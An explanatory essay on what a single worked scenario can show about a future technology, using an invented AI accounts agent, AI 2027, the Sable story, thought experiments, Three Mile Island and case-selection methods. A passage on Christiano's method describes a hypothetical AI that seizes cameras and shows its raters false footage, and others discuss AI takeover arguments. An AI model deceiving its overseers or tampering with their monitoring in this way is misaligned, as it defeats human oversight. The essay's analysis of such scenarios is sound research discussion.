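# Arguing from a single worked scenario about a future technology: what one case can show, and how to justify choosing it

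## What a worked scenario is and why people argue with one

A worked scenario is one imagined case that an author follows step by step, with named actors, events and often dates, to support a conclusion. It can cover a single hospital ward or the whole world over ten years. Military planners, policy analysts and business strategists have written scenarios since the 1950s, but few computer scientists used them until recently. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched ten years of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. About two a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. Artificial intelligence (AI) was the main subject of 21 of the papers, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

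Barnett and colleagues also found that the field has no agreed vocabulary, so it helps to distinguish a worked scenario from related methods. A numerical forecast gives the probability of a stated event, such as a 30% chance that something happens before 2030. Anyone can score it once the date has passed, but it doesn't explain how the event would come about. A set of alternative scenarios describes several futures chosen to differ from one another. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five. GO-Science built them by combining six factors that it judged both influential and highly uncertain. It left out any response by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against each future.

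A case study describes something that happened, so the facts can contradict the author. A researcher studying a real firm, for example, may find an invoice that doesn't fit her theory. In a worked scenario, the author invents every event, so she can be surprised only by what follows from her own assumptions.

### An invented example

Consider an invented argument, the accounts example. An author claims that within three years AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by operating other software) will do the work of company accounts departments without human checking. In support, the author follows one firm of 200 people through five stages:

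1. The firm connects the agent to its systems: the bank, the ledger, the payroll and the inbox where invoices arrive.
2. The agent's error rate comes down to a level that the firm can accept.
3. The firm's auditor, the outside accountant who examines its yearly accounts, accepts books that no employee has checked.
4. The firm and its software supplier settle who is liable when the agent pays the wrong person.
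5. The firm reorganises the staff who used to do the work.

The story is about one firm, but the conclusion is about company accounts departments in general. The target population is all the real or possible cases that the author means the conclusion to cover. Here it is unclear whether that includes the part-time bookkeeper at a ten-person building company, or the finance division of an international bank. An author who leaves this open can dismiss a counterexample about the bank by saying that the claim was only about smaller firms.

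A representative case resembles the target population in the features on which the conclusion depends. In the accounts example, those features include the state of the firm's records, the cost of a mistake and the auditor's demands. A firm of ordinary size, trade and turnover could still be unrepresentative because it keeps ten years of records in one tidy database and most firms do not. An unusual business, such as a zoo, could be representative if its invoices and auditor were typical.

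A detail in a scenario is load-bearing if changing it would change the conclusion. Suppose the firm makes garden furniture in Leeds. That detail is probably not load-bearing, because the five stages would go the same way if the firm made doors in Hull. The auditor's consent is load-bearing. If the auditor insists that somebody review the books every month, the agent may still do nine tenths of the work, but "without human checking" is no longer true of this firm. The figure of 200 staff is harder to classify. A larger firm might have approval rules that would stop the agent at the first stage, or it might not, and a reader cannot tell from the story whether the author considered this. The AI Futures Project, which writes long scenarios about AI, admits in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that a scenario does not by itself show which details are load-bearing, so debates can end up focusing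 on minor ones.

### Four purposes

Authors write worked scenarios to predict, to illustrate a general argument, to test a plan or to recommend a course of action. What counts as a good objection depends on the author's purpose.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a prediction, told in dated instalments, of how AI companies might come to build superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, while acknowledging that they depict one of many possible futures. Most work in the scenario tradition has a less ambitious aim. Barnett and colleagues, summarising the older literature, write that scenarios do not predict the future but help people think about the uncertainties they face. It is fair to object to a prediction on the grounds that events will probably go some other way.

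The same objection doesn't work against a scenario used only as an illustration. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote one of three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. They explain in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the story isn't a prediction. In another entry there, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they describe the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same endpoint and rest their case on the arguments in Part I. A reader who finds a step of the story silly therefore hasn't refuted those arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers vague theory in place of evidence and supports it with parables, including the Sable story. The dispute is really about whether the arguments in Part I are sound, since the story can't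 make up for weak ones.

An author can test a plan by writing a story in which it succeeds and looking for the point where the story stops being believable. The AI Futures Project did this with its own proposal for a pause in AI development, which the United States and China would agree before either had an AI better at programming than the best humans. While writing the story, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that each side was complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. It added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed its real policy priorities to match. This finding hardly depends on how likely the two governments are to agree such a pause. The group also says that passing the test proves little. It compares the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client can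 reasonably demand but would not treat as sufficient reason to award the contract.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives only in 2040. The group describes the text as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but says that the effects it depicts once governments have adopted the plan are predictions. The recommendation and the predictions need to be judged separately, because a critic can think the deal is politically hopeless but the forecast of its effects is right, or the other way round.

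The accounts example could serve any of the four purposes. As a prediction, it fails if accounts staff are still checking the agent's work three years on. As an illustration, it would only make a general argument concrete, perhaps one about the falling price of AI labour, and a critic would have to attack that argument rather than the example. A finance director who hopes to dismiss her whole department could write the same five stages as a test of her plan, and might discover at the third stage that she had never asked the auditor. A consultant could publish the stages as advice. The wording would hardly change between uses, which is one reason readers confuse the purposes.

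A label on the first page may not prevent this. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is written as an investment memo from June 2028 that looks back on mass layoffs of office workers and collapsing consumer spending. The investment research firm opened it with the words "a scenario, not a prediction" and presented it as a way to model a neglected risk. It appeared on a Sunday in February 2026. McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, reports that US shares lost about $700 billion when trading opened the next day, and that Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone, which seemed to have little in common except a mention in the memo, fell much further than the market. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says more cautiously that the dip "may have been" the first caused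 in part by a self-published work of fiction.

The pattern among the named companies is the best evidence that the memo moved prices, but it is weaker evidence that investors took the memo for a prediction. An investor who read the memo just as Citrini intended, and raised their estimate of the chance of such a crisis from 1% to 3%, would also have had a reason to sell.

### From workshop exercise to published argument

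The current fashion for AI scenarios comes partly from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In June 2021 it held a two-day online workshop. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) set out the plan: participants would write plausible future histories of the world, or "vignettes", point out the implausible parts of each other's, revise them and repeat. They might ask, for example, "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" They didn't need literary talent, or even realistic views at the start. Kokotajlo's own contribution was *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year future history from 2022 to 2026.

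By October the exercise had become a standing project. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) has a list of five purposes:

- to check that abstract views about the future of AI have plausible concrete versions, especially stories of extinction and proposals for a safe outcome
- to develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through
- to notice themes that recur from story to story
- to fill out the space of plausible futures with examples, and so reduce bias in thinking about them
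- to keep a collection for other people to use

Most of the purposes on the list concern effects on the writers themselves. The list doesn't include forecasting or persuading the public. The method was correspondingly loose. Writers drafted a vignette, asked for comments on its realism, and revised it until the criticism died down. AI Impacts admitted that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios. This is a problem for the fourth purpose, because a collection of vivid scenarios reduces bias only if someone looks for the ones that are missing.

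The worked scenario began as an exercise that colleagues did on each other's drafts. The long scenarios of 2025 and 2026 keep that form but are written for outsiders, and they now reach millions of readers. Kokotajlo and his coauthors drew on feedback from over 100 people for *AI 2027* and hoped to start a broad public conversation. Citrini wrote for investors. *AI 2040*, which took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year before its launch in July 2026, is addressed to governments.

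### Whether a single story helps

People who think seriously about AI disagree about whether arguing from scenarios is a good idea. Supporters say people think better about a specific story than about abstractions. Someone can argue for years that America must "beat China" in AI without asking what it would do with the lead, but they would have to answer that question to write the next part of a story. Scenarios also make disagreements easier to find. Two people who argue about whether AI will "transform the economy" may never learn where they differ, whereas a reader of the accounts example can point to the third stage and say that no auditor would sign. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions let everyone see years later who was right.

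The sceptics answer that a single path suggests a confidence nobody has. In their view, the range of possible futures gets harder to map the further ahead one looks, and a dated sequence of events looks like a claim to have mapped it. They suspect that past a certain point the detail is made up. The scenario form also makes it hard to express uncertainty, even for an author who wants to. The AI Futures Project points out how awkward it would be to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises its AI industry, and then carry on with the plot.

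The two sides disagree less about uncertainty than this suggests. Defenders of scenarios mostly accept that the range of possible futures is wide. They say they write up one sample from that range because it is easier to explain to an outsider than the whole range. In 2021 Kokotajlo admitted to making "a bunch of stuff up" to reach the detail he wanted, and he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. While writing it, he had become painfully aware of how little he knew about the future.

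That admission points to what probably divides them. Much of the benefit that defenders describe goes to the author, who has to decide what happens next and discovers what she doesn't know, while the harm that sceptics describe falls largely on the reader, who sees the finished version without her hesitations. In the accounts example, the author may have spent a week unsure whether any insurer would cover the firm, then written one sentence about liability that shows none of that doubt. But readers also learn from concrete cases, and the AI Futures Project warns that authors too can grow more confident while staying confused about the parts they glossed over. The evidence for the benefits is also mostly testimony from people who write scenarios and like doing so. The verification gap is better evidence, because there the writing changed a plan and the group can say exactly how.

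Authors can tell readers some of what they are unsure about. *AI 2027* came with footnotes, expandable boxes and separate research supplements. The AI Futures Project recommends these for showing which parts of a scenario its writers are sure of and which details matter, and they help the readers who open them.

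## Decide which claim the case has to support

An author could use the same story to support the claim that AI agents could run an accounts department, or the claim that they will probably run most accounts departments. The story would strongly support the first claim but give very little support to the second. Authors can easily slide from the first to the second because they don't have to change the plot.

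### Six claims, from easiest to hardest

The weakest claim an author can make is that an outcome is possible. One case is enough to support this if it is coherent, meaning that its events don't contradict each other or the known facts. Showing that a case is coherent takes detail. If banks give payment rights only to named employees, the accounts example fails at the step where the firm connects the agent to its systems, and a one-line version would not reveal the problem.

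One case can also refute a universal claim. If an accountant says that company books always need a human check, a single firm that manages without one proves her wrong. That firm has to be real if she was describing how companies operate today. But if she meant that no company could ever manage without a human check, a coherent story about an imagined firm is a counterexample, and she has to find a flaw in it or weaken her claim.

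A slightly more ambitious author claims that a certain mechanism could operate. For example, falling error rates could lead auditors to stop asking for human review, because after years of finding nothing wrong they no longer see a reason to ask. By following one firm, the author can check that each step could lead to the next, but she can't learn how strong the effect is, such as whether one auditor in ten would react this way or nine in ten.

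A single invented case gives much weaker support to the remaining claims. Success in the hardest setting would be a good reason to expect the technology to work elsewhere, but an author can make the agent succeed at a bank with forty subsidiaries simply by writing that it did. To claim that the technology works in the usual setting, she needs a representative case, and she can't show from the story alone that its firm is representative. The hardest claim to support is that the technology will probably work, meaning that real firms will adopt it and it will do the job by the stated date. Agents might handle ordinary firms' books well and still not be adopted because insurers refuse to cover them.

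| Claim | In the accounts example | What the story of one firm contributes | What the author still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is possible | An accounts department could run without human checking | Enough, if the story is coherent | Nothing more |
| A universal claim is false | It is wrong that a person must always check the books | Enough, if the firm falls within the claim | Agreement on what "always" covers |
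| A certain mechanism could operate | Fewer errors could lead auditors to drop their demand for human review | A check that the steps fit together | Evidence of how strong the effect is |
| It works even in the hardest setting | Agents can do the accounts of an international bank | Very little, since the author decides that the agent succeeds | A real trial, and a reason to think the bank is the hardest case |
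| It works in the usual setting | Agents can do the accounts of an ordinary firm | A description of what success would involve | Evidence about ordinary firms' records, auditors and losses from mistakes |
| It will probably work | Most accounts departments will stop human checking within three years | A list of the things that have to happen | A probability for the whole sequence, and for the date |

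The table reflects a difference between "always" and "usually". One exception makes "always" false, but "usually" is a claim about proportions, and one success is compatible with almost any proportion. A success can be very weak evidence for "usually", depending on how the case was chosen. Suppose a reader has no idea what share of firms could manage without human checking, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her probability that most firms could do so is then 50%. She learns that one real firm, picked at random, has done it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her probability should rise to 75%. Suppose instead that a software supplier picked the firm from a hundred randomly chosen customers because it had succeeded. She then learns only that at least one of the hundred succeeded, and her probability rises from 50% to about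 50.5%.

In a worked scenario, the author decides whether the firm succeeds, so only the reasons given in the story should persuade the reader, not the success itself.

### Writing the story out as an argument

Those reasons are easier to judge outside the story. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar method, the thought experiment, in which physicists work out what would happen in an imagined set-up. Norton (2004), in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument presented as a picture or a story. Since thinking alone can't supply new facts about the world, a thought experiment can only transform what the thinker already knows. So anyone can, in principle, rewrite it as premises and a conclusion, and should believe the result only as far as the rewritten argument supports it. Norton also holds that performing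 a thought experiment is just working through that argument, though he grants that this is partly a matter for psychologists.

One of his examples is a rapidly spinning disk that Einstein imagined in 1912, which somebody measures by laying down short rods. Norton's version, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. In ordinary (Euclidean) geometry, the circumference of a disk is π times its diameter.
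2. A disk at rest obeys Euclidean geometry.
3. A rod lying along the radius of the spinning disk moves at right angles to its own length, so according to special relativity its length stays the same.
4. A rod lying along the rim moves in the direction of its own length, so according to special relativity it contracts.
5. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and the measured circumference is more than π times the measured diameter.
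6. So the geometry of the spinning disk is not Euclidean.

All the physics is in the premises. The list omits what the disk is made of and who holds the rods, which Norton would call irrelevant particulars. He notes that the elevator in another of Einstein's thought experiments may be wood, steel or brass. Writing out the premises is one way to find out which details of a scenario the conclusion depends on.

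Writing out the premises also helps when two stories disagree. Joseph Petzold suggested to Einstein in 1919 that the disk could be treated as a set of nested rings. Each ring contracts in the direction of its motion, so the circumference comes out at less than π times the diameter. Both versions sound reasonable as stories, but writing out their premises shows that Einstein contracts the measuring rods while Petzold contracts the disk. Anyone can produce a similar pair for the accounts example, with the auditor signing in one story and refusing in the other. Rereading them won't settle which is right, but an author who finds the premise on which they differ will at least know whom to ask.

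Norton's thesis covers all thought experiments, so, as he acknowledges, a single counterexample would defeat it. His main opponent, James Robert Brown, believes counterexamples exist, and in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* he relies above all on Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. On his view, if a musket ball is tied to a cannonball, the pair should fall faster than the cannonball alone because it is heavier, but also more slowly because the musket ball acts as a drag. It can't do both, so Aristotle was wrong, and Brown thinks it is now obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed. The argument involved no new observation, and its result isn't a truth of logic, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Brown concludes that in a few special cases people perceive a law of nature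 directly, with the mind's eye, though they can misperceive it.

He isn't impressed that Norton has managed to rewrite every example so far. If someone could reproduce all our judgements about which of two people is bigger by counting their molecules, nobody would conclude that people judge size that way. Norton answers that people know darkness and distance make eyesight worse, but they have no such guide to when the mind's eye is reliable, so they can't choose between two thought experiments that conflict.

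An author writing about accounts departments can leave this dispute open. Brown claims that only a few thought experiments give direct insight into nature, and that these reveal laws of nature, but whether an auditor signs the accounts is not a question about laws of nature. Even Galileo's example fits the asymmetry between refuting and establishing a claim. The contradiction refutes Aristotle's theory at once, and Brown needs direct insight mainly for the positive conclusion about how bodies fall.

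The accounts example, written out in Norton's manner, looks like this:

1. The bank, the ledger, the payroll and the inbox allow an agent to do everything that accounts staff do with them.
2. The agent makes few enough errors for the firm to accept.
3. The firm can establish that the error rate is acceptable without employing anyone to check.
4. The auditor will sign accounts that no employee has reviewed.
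5. The firm and its supplier can agree who pays for the agent's mistakes, on terms that both can afford.
6. Once all this is in place, the managers will actually stop the checking.
7. All of it happens within three years.
8. Therefore this firm's accounts department will run without human checking within three years.
9. Other accounts departments in the target population resemble this one in everything on which premises 1 to 7 depend.
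10. Therefore company accounts departments in general will run without human checking within three years.

The original five stages left out how the firm measures errors, whether its managers act on what they learn, and whether other firms are similar. The obvious way to measure errors is to have someone check a sample, but the author says human checking will disappear. She could reply that she meant only routine checking, but that would be a different claim, and she should state it. The premise about managers is also easy to overlook. A cautious finance director might keep two people on for years after they were no longer needed.

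The resemblance between firms is a bigger problem, because the general conclusion depends on it entirely and the story doesn't support it. The author doesn't need the resemblance to show that the outcome is possible. She needs only to show that the first seven premises can all be true together, and a story tests that quite well because it puts them all in the same firm at the same time. To show that the outcome is probable, she needs all the premises, including the resemblance, to be likely to be true together.

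Norton admits that the argument may be harder to follow than the thought experiment it replaces. The list above is duller than the story. An author can publish both and treat the list as the version she will defend.

### When one failure story is enough

When a project needs only a counterexample, a single story can be enough. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), uses this approach. He wants a way of training AI that would not produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction, however the facts about neural networks turn out. Because that is close to a universal claim, he proposes a training method, looks for one plausible story in which it leads to such a system, and repairs or abandons the method if he finds one.

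In one of his examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each plan it might carry out. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI learns to choose plans that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't recognise, take control of the cameras and make them show false footage. That footage looks better than footage of any real future, so the AI chooses the plan.

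Christiano thinks something like this story is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. The exact probability hardly matters here, because he is looking for a method that works even in the worst plausible case, and the story is enough to rule this method out.

A story about an AI failing has to be plausible to count against a training method. Christiano considers a story plausible if it is consistent with what he knows about the world, and he tests this by adding detail, such as how the AI fools people or how someone gets into the cameras. One of his stories failed the test because its AI predicted human behaviour by simulating the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He then found a more complicated version without the contradiction, so the training method still had a plausible way to fail. If a critic finds a contradiction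 that nobody can repair, that particular story no longer counts against the method.

If he can't find a failure story, that doesn't prove the method safe, since there may be one nobody has thought of. He expects work on paper to produce at most a convincing argument that survives some years of attempts to break it, and he accepts that experiments could still reveal failures nobody anticipated. He also concedes that his standard of proof is looser than the usual one in theoretical computer science, because nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify the network of points and lines on which an algorithm runs slowly.

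Suppose a supplier promises that no forged invoice will ever get past its agent. One plausible story in which a forged invoice does get past is a good reason to reject the promise. But readers would be wrong to take such a story for a forecast, because it doesn't show whether the finance director would lose £500 a year or £5 million.

### Where present systems are a poor guide

Machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses thought experiments to forecast, not just to supply counterexamples. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) argues for this use, starting from the observation that machine learning systems often acquire abilities nobody designed, simply because developers make the systems larger. Forecasters who extend today's trends will tend to miss these changes. Comparing future systems with people would have drawn attention to long-term planning and to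 learning a subject from one reading of a textbook, neither of which the systems of the time did well. But the comparison also tempts forecasters to assume that an AI will be like a person in other ways.

So he adds a third starting point, which is to imagine that the AI is a perfect optimiser and ask what it would do. For example, a system that perfectly optimised for producing likely text would have no inherent reason to tell the truth, so one should expect it to repeat falsehoods that people often write. In another thought experiment, he supposes that AI agents come to do most of their learning on the job, after their developers have finished training them. Their behaviour would then depend less on training and more on whatever drives they happened to have. Because learning on the job is fast, this change could happen suddenly, and a forecaster who only extended existing trends might never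 have considered it.

This is a good argument for taking a thought experiment seriously as a source of hypotheses, but it is harder to say how much to believe them. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems (such as brains, economies and ecosystems) 3, and thought experiments 2. He thinks relying almost entirely on either current systems or thought experiments is indefensible. If he can't strongly rule out a hypothesis from one of these three sources after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

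That is much more than "possible" but well short of "probable". It is one researcher's rule of thumb, not based on a count of how many past thought experiments came true. A commenter on the post doubted that general weights mean much, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others.

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt says he is usually sceptical at first when a thought experiment reaches a strange conclusion. Some of the scepticism fades when he remembers that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly. The rest comes from places where the thought experiment doesn't fit the way neural networks work, and he investigates those. He has found thought experiments more useful for identifying large problems than for getting the details right. Early ones, for instance, featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas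 he expects many AI systems of varying ability. This counts especially against long worked scenarios, since they consist mostly of details.

### One case meant to cover the rest

A bounding case is one said to be at least as demanding as every other, so passing it implies passing the rest. For example, a bridge that can hold a 40-tonne lorry can also hold a van. A genuine bounding case can therefore support a general conclusion on its own. The American nuclear industry relied on this reasoning for years before an accident showed that its version was flawed.

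Regulators and the industry had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was. One answer was a break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor. Engineers studied this accident diligently and designed plants to survive it, making it what they call a design-basis accident. According to *Attitudes and Practices*, part of the findings of the commission that later investigated, people came to believe that if a plant could control a large break, they need not worry about analysing "less important" accidents.

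At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a malfunction occurred at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. John Kemeny, who chaired the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), called it "extremely small and unimportant" in his account, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. A relief valve in the cooling system stuck open and water began to escape. The light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications. The Commission found that the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck valve didn't state that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed a separate block valve.

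The large break failed to cover this accident because the two made different demands. A large break requires an extremely fast reaction, so engineers had made the response automatic. A small leak develops slowly, and controlling it may depend on people understanding what is happening. It was easier on the equipment and harder on the operators. Written as premises, the industry's reasoning was:

1. The plant can survive a large break.
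2. A large break is at least as demanding as any smaller accident, in every respect that matters.
3. Therefore the plant can survive any smaller accident.

Engineers could have planned perfectly for the large break and still been wrong about smaller accidents, because the comparison in the second premise was false.

Experts already knew about accidents that could have shown the bounding case was wrong, but the bounding case had given people a reason to set them aside. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, pointed out in *Supplemental View* that experts had analysed and predicted this type of accident before it happened. He wanted to stop readers concluding from the accident that reactors in general were unsafe. In *Three Mile Island*, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigations and reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of the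 deficiencies for some time. The Commission had not considered most of them important, given its strategy for licensing and designing reactors.

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how, in 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer criticised design-basis accidents as arbitrary. He proposed that regulators analyse a spectrum of events and their probabilities. After Three Mile Island, the NRC paid more attention to severe accidents and human factors.

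Bounding arguments work for bridges because, roughly speaking, the only difference between vehicles that matters is their weight. Where cases differ in several ways that matter, the author has to show that her case is the most demanding in all of them. An international bank would fail this test as the setting for the accounts example. It has more transactions, currencies and regulators than other firms, but it also has orderly records and specialists who would notice if the agent went wrong. The ten-person building company has no such specialists and keeps half its receipts in a van, so an agent that can cope at the bank might still fail there.

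### A story about where every path leads

The claim that nearly every path leads to the same outcome is stronger than any of the six in the table. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this about superhuman AI, and the story of Sable in their 2025 book follows one path to human extinction. No single story could establish the claim, because it is compatible with any number of others in which a similar AI doesn't cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the story to establish it, since they call the plot arbitrary and rest their case on the book's arguments.

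Two premises in those arguments matter most here. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives an AI preferences that are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They also hold that an AI will at some point become powerful enough to defeat humanity, so every safeguard has to work the first time it is really needed. If both premises are true, the conclusion hardly depends on how the AI would defeat humanity, just as a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move.

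*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which the AI company Mechanize published in November 2025, objects to the use of fiction and to both premises. In the book's main chapter on why AIs would turn out misaligned, it counts roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research. It also argues that the book's analogy with evolution is bad, because evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. It therefore predicts a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get.

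They also doubt there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs able to defeat everyone. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accepts that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. It asks instead that the theory of doom make predictions about earlier systems, so that somebody can test it. This is narrower than insisting that only empirical evidence counts, which is how a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum read the essay. Without such predictions, the essay argues, the theory's defenders are like someone who suspects that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. The cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should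 believe it without specific evidence.

A defender of the book can concede that Sable is not evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) notes that few people object to imagined cases that only illustrate. Defenders answer the demand for testable predictions by saying that both sides could expect developers to get weak AI systems under control and to improve with practice. If so, good behaviour by a system too weak to win a conflict doesn't favour either view. The behaviour of a system that could win would be better evidence, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's view it would come too late to use.

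This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks well-behaved chatbots have already refuted the book, but it doesn't justify the words "nearly every". If the available evidence fits both views equally well, it can't make anyone nearly certain of either. That certainty has to come from the premises about training and the single chance to get it right, which are the ones in dispute.

The story can contribute a little to that dispute. If a reader thinks that people would have stopped Sable at a certain step, Yudkowsky and Soares can try to supply another plausible route to the same ending. If they manage this at every step, the reader has some reason to think that the paths converge, though a weak one, because inventive writers can find a way around almost any obstacle. Sceptics can also write a story in which a company notices the problem in the middle stage and fixes it, and ask Yudkowsky and Soares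 to find the flaw. If nobody can find one, that story refutes the claim that every path ends in extinction, but not the claim that nearly every path does.

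## Choose the case and justify the choice in writing

The accounts argument depends on other accounts departments resembling this one. The story can't show that they do, so the author has to support the premise by explaining why she picked this firm. Political scientists have the same problem with real cases, since someone who studies one city or one revolution usually wants to say something about the others.

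The real reason for choosing a case is often convenience. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) point out that researchers tend to pick a case because they have the time, money, expertise or access to study it, or because it is already well known. Those are respectable reasons for studying a case, but they don't show that it can represent other cases.

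Choosing a case at random avoids bias, but the case can easily be unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring simulated random selection using a feature that ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5 across the population. They drew 500 samples of a thousand cases each and 500 samples of five. Neither sample size produced bias, but the sample averages had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.009 for the large samples and 0.128 for the small ones, so many samples of five were far from the true average. By the same arithmetic, single cases drawn at random would vary even more, with a standard deviation of about 0.29.

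*A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* is more favorable to random choice. It compares nine methods by simulation, and simple random sampling is one of the three that generally did best. But an author writing about the future can't use random sampling, because the population of firms to sample from doesn't exist yet.

### Five ways to choose a real case

Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing a case deliberately, based on how it relates to the other cases. Their running example is wealth and democracy in 1995. Richer countries were usually more democratic, so one can draw a curve that predicts a country's democracy score from its income per head and see where each country falls relative to it.

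- A typical case lies close to the curve, as 26 countries did. A researcher can look inside it to find out how wealth and democracy are connected. If the curve leaves out something important, though, a country can lie on it and still be unusual.
- A deviant case lies far from the curve. Singapore was rich but much less democratic than the curve predicted. Such a case can reveal a cause that the theory omits, and it refutes any claim that allows no exceptions.
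- An extreme case has an unusual value on one measure. Qatar and Saudi Arabia had the lowest possible democracy score. They are good places to look for ideas about causes, as long as the researcher keeps the other countries in view and doesn't treat the extreme as normal.
- An influential case moves the curve itself. Nepal did so more than any other country, so a researcher might study it to check that the general result doesn't hang on one country. It doesn't need to be representative.
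- Diverse cases, of which there must be at least two, cover the range. Seawright and Gerring think they probably have a better claim to represent the population than any other small sample, including a typical case.

Two further methods compare matched pairs, so they need a second case.

All of this takes some knowledge of the population. Seawright and Gerring say that their methods, which they intend for causal explanation and not prediction, don't work where researchers know little about the population. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, calls it a big assumption that researchers know all the possible cases in advance, even for existing things such as protests and new political parties. Someone writing about what accounts departments will be like in three years knows less. She can survey today's firms, but she also has to argue that the relevant features won't change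 much.

### Favourable and hard cases

A single case carries more weight if few people would have expected its result. Harry Eckstein developed this idea in his 1975 essay *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* and called such cases crucial. Success counts heavily for a claim in a hard case, where the claim is hardest to satisfy, and failure counts heavily against it in a favourable case, where it is easiest to satisfy. Political scientists call these least-likely and most-likely cases, which is confusing because a most-likely case need not be a probable one. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls the reasoning from a hard case the "Sinatra inference", after the line "if I can make it there, I can make it anywhere".

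*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006), the best-known defence of single cases, rejects the common view that nobody can generalise from one case. Flyvbjerg argues that whether you can generalise depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. It looked for a workplace that followed every safety rule, because if solvents did harm there, they probably did harm in careless workplaces too.

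He also describes a study of Luton, an English town with high wages and stable employment. John Goldthorpe and his colleagues chose it in the 1960s as a favourable case for the theory that well-paid workers were becoming middle class. They found a separate working-class culture even there, which made the theory doubtful for less prosperous places.

Coppedge (2007) objects that political science has no truly crucial cases, because political events have many causes and those causes work only with some probability. He is right that one result can't settle a question about such events. But a case can be a harder test than most without being decisive, and Levy treats the evidence from it as shifting a prior expectation. Levy also restricts the method to theories that make fairly precise predictions.

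Researchers can also mislabel a case, as Flyvbjerg did. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study whether rational planning can withstand political power. Planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark, so he reasoned that if power defeated it in Aalborg, power would defeat it everywhere. Halfway through the research, he discovered that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce, which opposed the planners, was also much stronger than its equivalents elsewhere. A defeat in Aalborg would therefore be little evidence that planning would lose in a town where both sides were weak. Flyvbjerg had missed this because researchers had studied local planning far more than local power.

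When some features of a case make it harder and others make it more favourable, the author can't call it hard or favourable overall until she has looked at all of them. The same is true of a bounding case. The solvents clinic didn't have this problem because good ventilation and clean floors both reduce exposure.

In the accounts example, the choices would look like this:

| Kind of case | A firm that would fit | What it could help to show, if the firm were real |
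|---|---|---|
| Typical | One whose records, auditor and losses from mistakes are like most firms' | How the change happens in an ordinary firm |
| Diverse | A small builder, a manufacturer and a bank | Whether the same steps work across the range |
| Extreme | One that already has almost no accounts staff | Ideas about what allows firms to cut staff |
| Deviant | One with tidy records and a willing auditor that still checks everything | An obstacle that the author left out |
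| Influential | One customer whose results raise a supplier's published average | Whether the average depends on that customer |
| Favourable | One with a single tidy database and few unusual payments | If the agent fails here, it will probably fail in messier firms |
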